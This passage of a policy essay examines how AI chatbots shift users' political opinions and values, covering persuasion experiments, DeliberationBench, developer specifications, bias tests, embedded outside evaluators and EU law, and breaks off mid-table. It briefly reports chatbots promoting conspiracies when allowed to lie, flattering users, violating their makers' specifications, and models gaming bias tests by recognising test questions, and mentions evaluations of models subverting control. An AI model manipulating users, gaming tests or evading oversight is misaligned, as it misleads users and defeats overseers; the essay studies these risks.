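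That study left open whether AI persuasion favors the truth or whichever side the AI takes. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant talked with a model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory the participant was unsure about. The researchers' instructions allowed the models to lie.

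The models could substantially raise belief in conspiracies as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterward. As with flattery, a developer that relied on users' ratings could reward the more harmful conversation.

Other results were more encouraging. Arguments against a conspiracy theory were more likely than arguments for one to change someone's belief by a large amount, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguments for one. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Developers can therefore give true claims an advantage they don't have by default.

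Popular chatbots seem to handle propaganda fairly well at their ordinary settings. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, describes a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The test used questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

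Chatbots can also make political views less extreme when designed to. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports that AI reduced polarization on the war in Ukraine and immigration policy. In the first of two experiments, the reduction was 20 percentage points and lasted a month. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes experiments by Timon Hruschka and Markus Appel in which 1,035 Americans discussed a strongly held political position with a chatbot that challenged it. Their views also became more moderate. But a chatbot told to disagree is very different from one at its default settings, especially if the default is to flatter.

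### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested chatbots close to their defaults and proposed using deliberative polls to judge whether a chatbot's influence is good. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of citizens about an issue, then survey them again after they have studied balanced materials, discussed the issue in small groups with people who disagree with them, and questioned experts from competing sides.

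The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Some were about taxes, benefits, energy and voting, such as making federal election day a holiday. Others were about how chatbots should behave.

They then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. In the policy conversations, the model's only standing instruction was not to reveal its name or maker. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

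About 44 percent of people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on American political issues and 1.30 on chatbot policy. Some of this movement occurred because people rarely answer the same question exactly the same way twice. But the policy conversations did shift views compared with the travel conversations.

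Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. An association this strong would arise by chance only 1 or 2 percent of the time. The travel group showed no such pattern, so answering the survey or talking to a chatbot doesn't alone explain it.

The chatbots did not bring people closer together, however.

| Measure, on the 0-to-10 scale | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
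|---|---|---|
| Change in the spread of views (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 on political issues, +0.10 on chatbot policy |
| Change in the gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The rise in the spread was not clearly larger than in the travel group, so the chatbots may not have caused it. Still, the experiment does not support the assumption behind Burn-Murdoch's formula that ordinary chatbots reduce polarization. Hewitt and colleagues suspect flattery is responsible, since chatbots are more likely than other citizens to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

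The researchers found no overall difference in how the six models changed people's views, even though participants rated conversations with DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and those with GPT-5 as considerably less so. Hewitt and colleagues see the similar effects as some reassurance that no model has a peculiar political influence. The result also suggests that users may not be able to escape the models' shared influence by switching between them.

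### Judging the process instead of the direction

To judge whether its model influences views on wind power in a good way, a developer could use DeliberationBench, which compares users with citizens who studied balanced materials and argued with one another. People who disagree about wind power can still agree that such deliberation is a fair way to change someone's mind. If the developer instead checked whether users moved toward its own view of how much wind power the country should have, it would be choosing the public's opinion.

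Matching the result of a fair process doesn't show that a chatbot used one. It could look up the results of old deliberative polls and press users toward them with misleading arguments. It would score very well, even though its users had not weighed anything for themselves.

The average opinion can also shift by the same amount whether people's views move closer together or further apart. For example, an opponent of a proposal might start at 2 and a supporter at 8. A deliberative poll might move them to 4 and 7, and a flattering chatbot might move them to 2 and 9. The average rises from 5 to 5.5 in both cases, but the poll halves the gap between them and the chatbot widens it.

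For these reasons, Hewitt and colleagues advise developers not to train models to score well on the benchmark. They also acknowledge that experts had to choose the materials for the original polls, that all the data come from Americans, and that old polls go out of date. They left out immigration because the relevant information had changed too much. A chatbot that departs from a poll's result may have given better information than the poll did, so each large difference needs a closer look. They consider a difference especially worrying if it would benefit the model's developer.

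### Four policies for one question

A developer that wants to improve public reasoning still has to decide how its model should handle a particular question. Suppose a user asks, "Shouldn't we let in fewer immigrants, since they commit so much crime?" The developer could choose among four policies.

| Policy | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Say nothing on contested matters | Declines to discuss immigration policy |
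| Present balance | Gives the main arguments for lower and higher immigration, including concerns about crime and the replies to them |
| Correct factual errors | Checks the claim about crime against research on the user's country and leaves the policy question to the user |
| Encourage reflection on values | Asks how the user ranks safety, jobs and help for refugees, and whether the user would still want fewer immigrants if they committed no more crime than other people |

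Silence keeps the developer from arguing for a side, but leaves the user's belief about crime unchanged, whether it is right or wrong. The user may then ask a more partisan source. The developer also has to decide what counts as contested. If a politician's denial is enough to make a fact contested, politicians can stop chatbots from discussing inconvenient facts by denying them.

Balance suits the question of how many immigrants to admit, because people with the same facts can still disagree about it. But whether immigrants commit more crime is a factual question. Most American research finds that immigrants go to prison less often than people born in the United States, while crime statistics in several European countries show foreign citizens overrepresented. Giving equal weight to "more crime" and "less crime" would mislead users in both places.

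Presenting several views may help a chatbot reach people who distrust official sources. PsyPost reports that people who believe in conspiracy theories tend to trust news chatbots that do this. One of the studies it describes had only 177 participants, and trusting a chatbot helps people only if its information is good.

Even a developer that only corrects errors has to choose which true facts to present. For example, a town of 100,000 people might have 1,000 crimes a year, or 10 per 1,000 residents. If 10,000 immigrants arrive and commit crimes at half that rate, they add 50 crimes a year. The total rises to 1,050, but the rate falls to about 9.5 per 1,000. A chatbot could truthfully answer that immigration increased the number of crimes or that it lowered the crime rate. A fair correction would give both figures and explain why they differ.

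Reflecting on values can show what the disagreement is really about. If the user would want fewer immigrants even if immigration had no effect on crime, correcting the crime figures won't address the user's main reason. But the chatbot has to choose which values to mention and in what order. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, chatbots shifted people's value priorities, at least briefly, even though they were told not to argue for any value. Trying to help users examine their values could therefore change those values.

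A chatbot can combine these policies. It might correct the claim about crime, present both sides of the policy question, and offer questions about values if the user wants help deciding.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for something close to that combination. By default, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions, use neutral wording, and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues. Claude should also avoid false balance and say plainly what the evidence shows when the evidence is clear. Anthropic asks Claude to encourage independent thinking, respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, and consider users' long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

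OpenAI's position has changed since the first draft of its Model Spec. According to OpenAI, that 2024 draft included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Taken literally, this could discourage a model from correcting the claim about immigrants and crime. OpenAI says the February 2025 version had a section called "Seek the truth together", which told models to help users make their own decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". It also barred models from steering users by selectively emphasizing or omitting important perspectives, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*.

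OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only explicit instructions can override, so a model shouldn't gradually adopt a user's version of the facts to please them. OpenAI also promises never to use system prompts in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity. That promise covers one of the fastest ways a developer can deliberately steer a model, but it doesn't cover unintended bias from training.

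The companies differ most over how much moral judgment a model should exercise. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, so Claude has some freedom to decide that a frightened user needs reassurance more than statistics. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own. If models chose which instructions to follow based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI's approach should make departures from the rules easier to spot, while Anthropic's may work better for questions the rules didn't anticipate.

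Both documents describe intentions, and models can fall short of them. For example, the model behind ChatGPT leaned strongly left in the Washington Post's test. A developer's own interests can also conflict with its promises. The critique in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* raises the question of how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to researchers investigating the company or users comparing Claude with its competitors.

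### Whether any default is neutral

Supporters of a more active role argue that developers can't avoid influencing the public, so they should at least do it thoughtfully. Even a chatbot with no political mission can favor one side. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that six chatbots supported a policy about 70 percent of the time when the question presented it as already in force, but only about 34 percent of the time when the question presented the same trade-off as a new proposal. A developer that leaves such a tendency alone helps whoever benefits from current policy.

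This argument shows that a developer can't stay out of politics by doing nothing, but not that all kinds of influence are equally acceptable. A judge inevitably influences a jury by choosing which evidence to admit, but that doesn't entitle the judge to argue for a conviction. Similarly, developers can choose defaults that leave more of the decision to the user. In this case, a developer could train its model to give the same advice whether a policy is old or new, unless the expense or disruption of changing it justifies different advice.

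### When experts are wrong

Some expert opinion is bound to be mistaken, and a chatbot that repeats it to a billion people spreads the mistakes. From Arse to Elbow argues that some ideas now on the fringe will turn out to be right, and that centrists sometimes dismiss left-wing criticism by calling it a conspiracy theory. Matthews also admits that the television networks' consensus was slanted. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in support of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation in the South. A few years later, Smith could say the same things without trouble. A chatbot trained to favor moderate opinion in 1961 might have advised Americans against supporting the Freedom Riders.

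Such errors are harder to correct when people's views become less varied. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a factual question, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is almost certain to be right. Now suppose they all adopt the answer of a chatbot that is right 95 percent of the time. Each person is right much more often, but the majority is wrong 5 percent of the time, and then nobody disagrees. Real people share sources and influence one another, so their errors are far from independent and the loss would be smaller than in this example.

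These objections are strongest against a chatbot that presents the expert conclusion as final. They are weaker against one that gives the evidence, says how confident researchers are and mentions serious dissent, because its users have some chance of noticing a mistake. Expert opinion also deserves less weight on how many immigrants a country should admit than on whether immigrants commit more crime, since expertise in criminology doesn't settle how to weigh safety against helping refugees.

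### Consent and precedent

The people who choose a chatbot's defaults are not elected. Encyclopedia editors are not elected either, and few people object when they correct errors, but readers can see that an encyclopedia is meant to inform them. A developer needs much stronger permission to change what people value or how they vote than to tell them a crime rate. Letting the public help write the chatbot's rules could provide some of that permission, depending on who takes part and whether the developer has to act on their input.

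Whether a developer is being paternalistic, meaning that it overrides people's choices for their own good, depends mainly on what the user asked for. OpenAI's Model Spec says that a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it, and treats opening with questions about the ethics of tobacco as a violation. But an eldest child who asks what to do about a job abroad has invited a discussion of values. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that survey respondents asked for more challenge and correction from chatbots, although people don't always like being corrected.

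Even a well-meant policy of improving public reasoning can set a dangerous precedent, because governments and owners can call almost any influence an improvement. The US order on "woke AI" requires "truth-seeking", and the instruction that tilted Grok's posts about abortion called for "truthful and based insights". The Associated Press's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports on a study warning that chatbots could spread official limits on speech to a wider audience. If the public accepts that developers should shape opinion for its own good, it will have more trouble objecting when a government defines that good.

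Supporters of a policy can ask whether they would accept it from a developer whose politics they dislike. Many people could accept factual corrections from such a developer if the chatbot showed its sources and also reported facts that hurt the developer's side. They could also accept questions about their values if they had asked for help and the questions didn't lead to one answer. A policy of moving the public toward the political center is much harder to accept from such a developer, because few people who welcome a push toward the center-left from ChatGPT would welcome one toward the center-right from Grok.

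## Checks inside firms and by outside evaluators

People who would accept factual corrections from a chatbot, but not a push toward its maker's politics, need a way to tell the two apart. Developers publish rules for their models, consult the public, test for political bias and give outside evaluators access. Each of these checks could weaken the last premise of the steering argument, that the public has little power to correct a developer. The effect of each check depends on whether it reveals steering, whether it gives the public a say, and whether the developer can ignore it.

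| Check | Does it reveal steering? | Does it give the public a say? | Can the developer ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules and prompts | They reveal stated aims, but little about training or effects on users | Only a chance to complain | Yes, at some cost to its reputation |
| Public consultations | No | Yes, on the questions the developer asks | Yes |
| Political bias tests | They reveal tilts in answers on the tested topics | No | Yes, though outsiders can publish their own |
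| Embedded evaluators | They could, if someone asked them to look | No | Mostly, since it grants the access |

### What published rules leave out

When a developer publishes its rules, outsiders can compare them with its model's behavior. Researchers could trace Grok's tilt on abortion to a single guideline only because xAI had published it.

Much of what determines a model's values is private. Anthropic's constitution covers the general-access Claude models but not some specialized ones. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes all its training examples or the exact weight of each training score. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored OpenAI 0 for disclosing how it acquires training data. The company had named only broad sources, such as the public internet, partners, users and paid trainers.

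Even a complete constitution needs interpretation. Anthropic has Claude use the document to help produce training material, so in practice a phrase such as "long-term flourishing" means whatever Claude takes it to mean. For an eldest child with a job offer abroad, flourishing could mean taking the promotion or spending ten more years near their parents, and the published text would be the same in either case.

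Outsiders can test whether a model follows its rules by asking questions that bring two of its values into conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and other organizations, put more than 300,000 such questions to 12 models from four developers. The models disagreed substantially on over 70,000 of them. On the questions that caused the most disagreement, OpenAI's models were 5 to 13 times as likely to show frequent violations of OpenAI's own specification. The AI models that graded the answers often disagreed about what counted as a violation, which suggests some of the rules were unclear. Developers have a motive to look for faults in their rivals' models, but less reason to publicize faults that their own models share.

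System prompts are shorter and easier to read, but Neumann and colleagues point out that the developer, the company running the product and the user can't always see one another's instructions. They also warn that regulating the text of prompts could create a "false sense of control", since models don't always follow their prompts.

Publishing a model's instructions is most useful when the developer changes them. If Anthropic deleted its instruction to give balanced information on contested political questions, journalists could report the change the same day. They could not report an unpublished change to the model's training examples, though that change might have a larger effect.

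### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit organization, tried letting members of the public write a model's rules. The experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, had five main steps:

1. The organizers recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the country in age, gender, income and geography.
2. Participants used Polis, an online discussion tool, to vote on rules for an AI model and propose their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
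3. Polis sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns. The researchers removed unsuitable statements, merged similar ones and kept those with broad support in both groups.
4. They rewrote the surviving statements as instructions for comparing answers, such as an instruction to choose the more balanced response.
5. An AI model used these instructions to judge pairs of answers, and its judgments replaced human ratings in the fine-tuning of a new model.

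The method for resolving disagreement matters most for value priorities. Polis measures support across groups by multiplying together the shares of each group that agree, with a small correction for statements with few votes.

| Proposed rule | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give balanced information | 90% | 85% | 0.77 |
| Put family duty before career | 80% | 30% | 0.24 |
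| Put personal goals before family duty | 35% | 85% | 0.30 |

Multiplication stops a large group from outvoting a small one, which is an advantage over a simple majority. But here only the rule about balance would remain, and the model would have no public instruction on how to weigh careers against parents. Its answer to the eldest child would still favor one side, because of its training text or the company's other choices. A process that keeps only points of agreement therefore leaves the most disputed questions to the developer.

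About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. A model trained on it did as well on language and math tests as one trained on Anthropic's version, and showed less social bias in nine categories, including disability. The two models had similar political leanings, so asking the public for rules had not removed the source of those leanings.

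When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights drawn from this research. Anthropic chose which part of the public input to use, and it did not replace Claude with the public's model.

### Later consultations

OpenAI described a similar effort in *Collective alignment: public input on our Model Spec* (2025). More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to questions involving values and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared these rankings with those its specification implied, then used the disagreements to draft changes for its staff to consider.

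OpenAI accepted some changes and postponed or rejected others. For example, participants were more willing than the company to let models write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI kept its restriction because it feared mass political targeting. That decision may have protected the public from manipulation, though it also shows that OpenAI made the final decision. Even an accepted change affects users only once the company trains a model to follow it.

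The largest of these studies, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), began with a flaw in how developers collect ratings. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy, and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. If a model offers four answers that all favor the job abroad, someone who believes in family duty can only pick the least objectionable, and the developer records a vote for a career-minded answer. Adding more raters would not solve this problem, because they too could choose only from the answers the model offers.

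The researchers therefore had a model write sets of answers that deliberately differed in their values. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public collection of almost 200,000 comparisons. The collection preserves disagreement, so a developer could use it to train models for people with different values. But it doesn't determine what the default should be, and developers don't have to use it.

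Whoever combines such preferences must also decide how much weight to give each country. India has a fifth of the weight if the five countries count equally, but about two-thirds if they are weighted by population. The same answers could therefore support different defaults for the eldest child, depending on a formula that participants did not choose.

A developer that consults people after they have used chatbots for years may mistake part of its own influence for independent public opinion, as the earlier equations showed. Surveying both regular users and people who rarely use chatbots would help, although the second group may have picked up the same influence from friends.

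### Tests of political even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask why the Democratic approach to health care is best, and the other why the Republican approach is. A model loses points if it writes a thoughtful essay for one party and a few bullet points for the other. The test also measures how often the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

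| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. Anthropic repeated parts of the grading with other models, including GPT-5, and published the test so that others could run it. These steps reduce the risk that a model's favoritism toward its own answers skews the results, but if the models share a leaning, they may also apply similar standards of fairness.

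OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models with about 500 questions, some neutral and some worded like an angry partisan's complaints. An AI grader looked for faults such as dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, or covering only one side. GPT-5 showed less bias than earlier models, and mostly in response to emotionally charged questions, especially strongly liberal ones.

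OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias. The figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day that October, so 0.01 percent would be 250,000 answers a day. The share of answers on political topics that showed bias would be more informative.

Independent tests have reached less favorable results, partly because they measure something else. Anthropic tested whether models gave each side equally good help, while The Washington Post asked models for their own short answers to political questions. A model can help both sides equally well and still favor one when asked for its opinion. Andrew Hall and colleagues had about 10,000 Americans judge the slant of models' answers. This avoids relying on an AI grader, but people may see an answer as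 slanted because it contains an accurate fact they dislike.

A developer can also raise its score without making its model fairer in conversation. It could train the model to recognize questions that look like a test, or to add a sentence about the other side to every answer. Independent researchers can guard against this by keeping their questions secret and changing them regularly. They should also test the public app, since the version offered to programmers may have a different system prompt, no memory of the user and different search results.

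A larger problem is that these tests look for bias between political parties. Rahman and colleagues found that three chatbots moved people toward personal goals, a shift that a comparison of Democrats and Republicans would probably miss. Testers could write pairs of requests about careers and parents, but they would first have to suspect a bias toward personal goals.

### Monitoring users instead of answers

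Evaluators who measure changes in users do not need to guess where a tilt might be. A monitoring program could survey users' value priorities broadly, then look for the cause of any change. Hewitt and colleagues propose their comparison with deliberative polls as a monitoring tool, but their experiment measured attitudes only before and after a single conversation.

OpenAI took a step in this direction in March 2026, when it announced tools for following students' learning over time instead of relying on a final exam. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes them as a standard framework for such studies. A developer willing to track its product's effects on students' learning could also let researchers study its effects on users' values.

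Such a program could build on the year-long randomized study outlined earlier by using developers' updates. Before a developer changes its model's default behavior, an independent team randomly assigns half of a group of volunteers to get the new version immediately and half to keep the old one for a year. The team surveys everyone about their value priorities and several practical decisions before the change, every three months during the year, and again some months after both groups have the same version. People who use no chatbot answer the same surveys, which helps the team see what else is changing in society.

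Small effects require large groups. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none, each half needs about

n = 15.7/d²

people, where d is the effect size in standard deviations. Taking people's earlier answers into account multiplies this number by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between earlier and later answers. The last column assumes r = 0.7.

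| Effect to detect, d | People in each half | With earlier answers taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (the effect of GPT-4o's default history summaries) | 800 | 410 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 3,200 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 | 20,000 |

If half the volunteers stopped using the chatbot, the measured effect would shrink by about half, and the team would need four times as many volunteers to detect it. Developers have enough users for even the largest of these studies, while most universities could afford only the smallest.

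Volunteers would also talk to one another and to their families, and any influence that passed between the two halves would make the difference look smaller. To measure this influence, the developer could release the new version in some randomly chosen regions several months before others. Researchers could then compare whole communities, much as they compared towns with and without Fox News. They should report how much people's values vary as well as the average, in case flattery makes those values diverge.

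The program would need several kinds of data:

| Question | Data needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Did people's values change? | Repeated surveys of users and non-users | The independent team |
| Did the new version cause the change? | Each volunteer's version, dates and amount of use | The developer |
| What in the answers caused it? | Old model versions, and conversations that volunteers agree to share | The developer and volunteers |
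| Did anyone intend it? | Training instructions, test results and launch discussions | The developer |

The survey team could use random codes instead of names and withhold individual answers from the developer, which might otherwise use them for advertising or personalization. It should also publish its plan in advance and have the right to release the results whatever they are.

Researchers can run a smaller version without a developer's help. Hewitt and colleagues built their own chat website and connected it to six companies' models. Other researchers could offer volunteers a similar site for a year, vary the system prompt at random, and keep a complete record. But volunteers might keep using ChatGPT elsewhere, and the site would lack the real product's memory and advertisements. Outsiders also couldn't compare two versions of a model once the developer had withdrawn the old one.

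### What embedded evaluators may examine

Answering the question about intent would take someone inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had started work. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in a few categories, such as customer data and model designs, and METR can publicly object.

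These terms clearly improve on earlier arrangements. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

OpenAI's program, which began in November, is narrower. The nonprofit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

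The evaluators' assignments mostly concern whether models might act against their developers' intentions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describe the work at OpenAI. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) covers a second team at Anthropic, from the consulting company Accenture.

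| Evaluator | Developer | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Try to make models misbehave, assess their alignment and test safeguards |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Examine whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyze models' internal workings during training |
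| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Review whether internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |

None of these assignments, as announced, includes measuring changes in users' values. Transluce's comes closest because it covers manipulation. Yet a test for manipulation would probably pass an answer that contained no lies or pressure but gave the career four paragraphs and the parents one. A search for disobedient models could also miss deliberate steering by a developer, because the model would be doing what the company intended.

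The access could still be useful if someone widened the assignment. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's evaluators can receive training data, source code and monitoring records, depending on what each evaluation needs. With these, an evaluator could check whether raters were told to favor one side, or whether the model began to do so after a particular stage of training. An order from an executive might show up only in private messages, so the lack of Slack access is a serious gap for this purpose.

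Outside evaluators also face limits on what they can publish. Apollo can't report what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so directors may learn things that the public doesn't.

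Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Anthropic also wants evaluators to be financially independent of the companies they examine, but admits that no settled system exists to pay for their work. Accenture, which also earns money by helping businesses use AI, and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

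Gyges is right that METR could not order Anthropic to do anything, but underrates the effect of publishing evidence that other people can act on. NPR reports that METR's November findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research prompted calls for new regulation. A report that a model had shifted millions of users' priorities might have a similar effect.

### Who gave companies this role

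Better evidence would not settle whether a company should be writing values for a billion people. The historian Jill Lepore raised this objection in *Does A.I. Need a Constitution?* (The New Yorker, March 2026). The article's summary describes Anthropic's constitution as part of a "striking transfer of public responsibility" from constitutional government to technology firms. Claude's users cannot vote out the people who amend its constitution or have a court enforce it against Anthropic, as citizens can with a country's constitution.

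In the passage reproduced in the University of Chicago Law School's *Aziz Huq explores issues of AI alignment*, the law professor Aziz Huq, whom Lepore interviewed, argues that borrowed words like "constitution" and "oversight" suggest public accountability where no mechanism for it exists, and that companies benefit from the confusion. He allows that the companies may be entirely sincere.

Anthropic responds to part of this criticism in Claude's constitution. It uses "constitution" mainly to mean what constitutes Claude, and acknowledges that the legal comparison can mislead. It also concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. This rule could restrain a future executive, but Anthropic writes it, trains Claude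 on it and can remove it.

Developers can also point out that a model will have some values whether or not anyone writes them down, and that a public document is easier to criticize than a secret one. This is a good argument for publication but not for giving the company the final word, since a developer could publish its defaults and still accept outside decisions about them.

Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, respond to Anthropic's invitation to critics by recommending that it base its undefined ethical terms on human rights law. Governments negotiated those texts, and they have a better claim to represent the public than a company's employees do. But the texts are too general to determine most defaults. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects both the free choice of employment and the family as the fundamental unit of society, so it could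 support either decision by the eldest child.

A company could instead give the disputed decisions to an independent body, as Meta did for content on Facebook. The company announced plans for its Oversight Board, often called Facebook's Supreme Court, in 2018, and the board began work in 2020. According to Dorf on Law's *What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude* (2026), the board still exists but has mattered less since Meta largely abandoned content moderation, which the essay describes as an attempt to please the incoming Trump administration. Because the board was created to review moderation decisions, Meta could reduce its influence without overruling it.

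## Checks through competition law, media law and public alternatives

A developer can narrow the role of an oversight board it created, but it can't repeal a law. However, most of the laws that could limit steering were written to deal with cartels, broadcasters or dangerous products, and a slow shift in what people value doesn't fit any of these categories well.

### Mergers and the variety of models

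Competition authorities can challenge a merger that would substantially weaken competition. Under their 2023 guidelines, US authorities presume harm when a merger raises the concentration index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' percentage market shares. If shares were measured by website visits, combining Gemini and Claude would add 2 × 24.7 × 11.7, or about 578 points. Combining Claude and Grok would add only about 44 points, so the presumption would not apply, even though Grok differs from its main rivals on party politics.

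The index doesn't measure the content of the models' answers. Suppose five firms have equal shares. Answers from four of their models lean toward careers, at 0.5 on the scale used earlier, and answers from the fifth lean toward family duty, at −0.5. The last column rests on two assumptions: circumstances alone would leave the public average at zero, and the developers' pull is as strong as the pull of experience.

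| Market | Index | Average position of the models | Public average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal firms | 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Two of the career-minded firms merge | 2,800 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A career-minded firm buys the fifth firm and replaces its model | 2,800 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One career-minded firm splits into two with the same model | 1,800 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Both mergers raise the index equally, but only the second changes what the public hears. Breaking up a firm lowers the index but changes nothing for users if both halves keep the same model. An authority could treat variety as part of a product's quality and object to losing the fifth model, but it would need evidence that customers valued the difference.

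Some important deals also fall outside merger control or pass it easily. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a company whose chatbot, Pi, specialized in supportive personal conversations. The British competition authority treated the deal as a merger but cleared it because Inflection had not been a strong competitor. Merger law generally applies to changes of control, and Elon Musk already controlled both xAI and the social network X when xAI bought X in 2025.

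### Defaults, data and stored memory

Competition law can also stop a dominant company from paying for exclusive default placement, as the Google search case showed. Such a ban could help a rival assistant get onto phones, but it does less when the company that makes the phone's software also makes an assistant, since that company can promote its own product without paying anyone.

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", the largest platform companies. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the law lists search engines, but not generative AI, among the services it covers. They think ChatGPT could therefore be covered as a search engine if OpenAI meets the law's thresholds.

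Gatekeeper status would strengthen users' right to take their data elsewhere. The EU's general data protection law already lets people move personal data they provided to a company. That covers what a user typed into a chatbot, but European privacy regulators have interpreted it as excluding what the company infers from that data, such as an assistant's conclusion that the user cares most about career. The Digital Markets Act goes further, because it covers data generated by a person's activity and requires free, continuous access.

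These rights make it easier for users to leave, which makes a threat to leave more credible. A stored profile can carry over the old assistant's influence, so a better rule would also let users read and correct the profile before moving it.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Unlike competition law, the EU's AI Act addresses influence on users directly. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, beginning with harmful manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions that must all be met for that ban to apply. The table applies these conditions to an answer that spends four paragraphs on the eldest child's career and one on the parents.

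| Condition | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|
| A company sells, supplies or uses an AI system | Yes |
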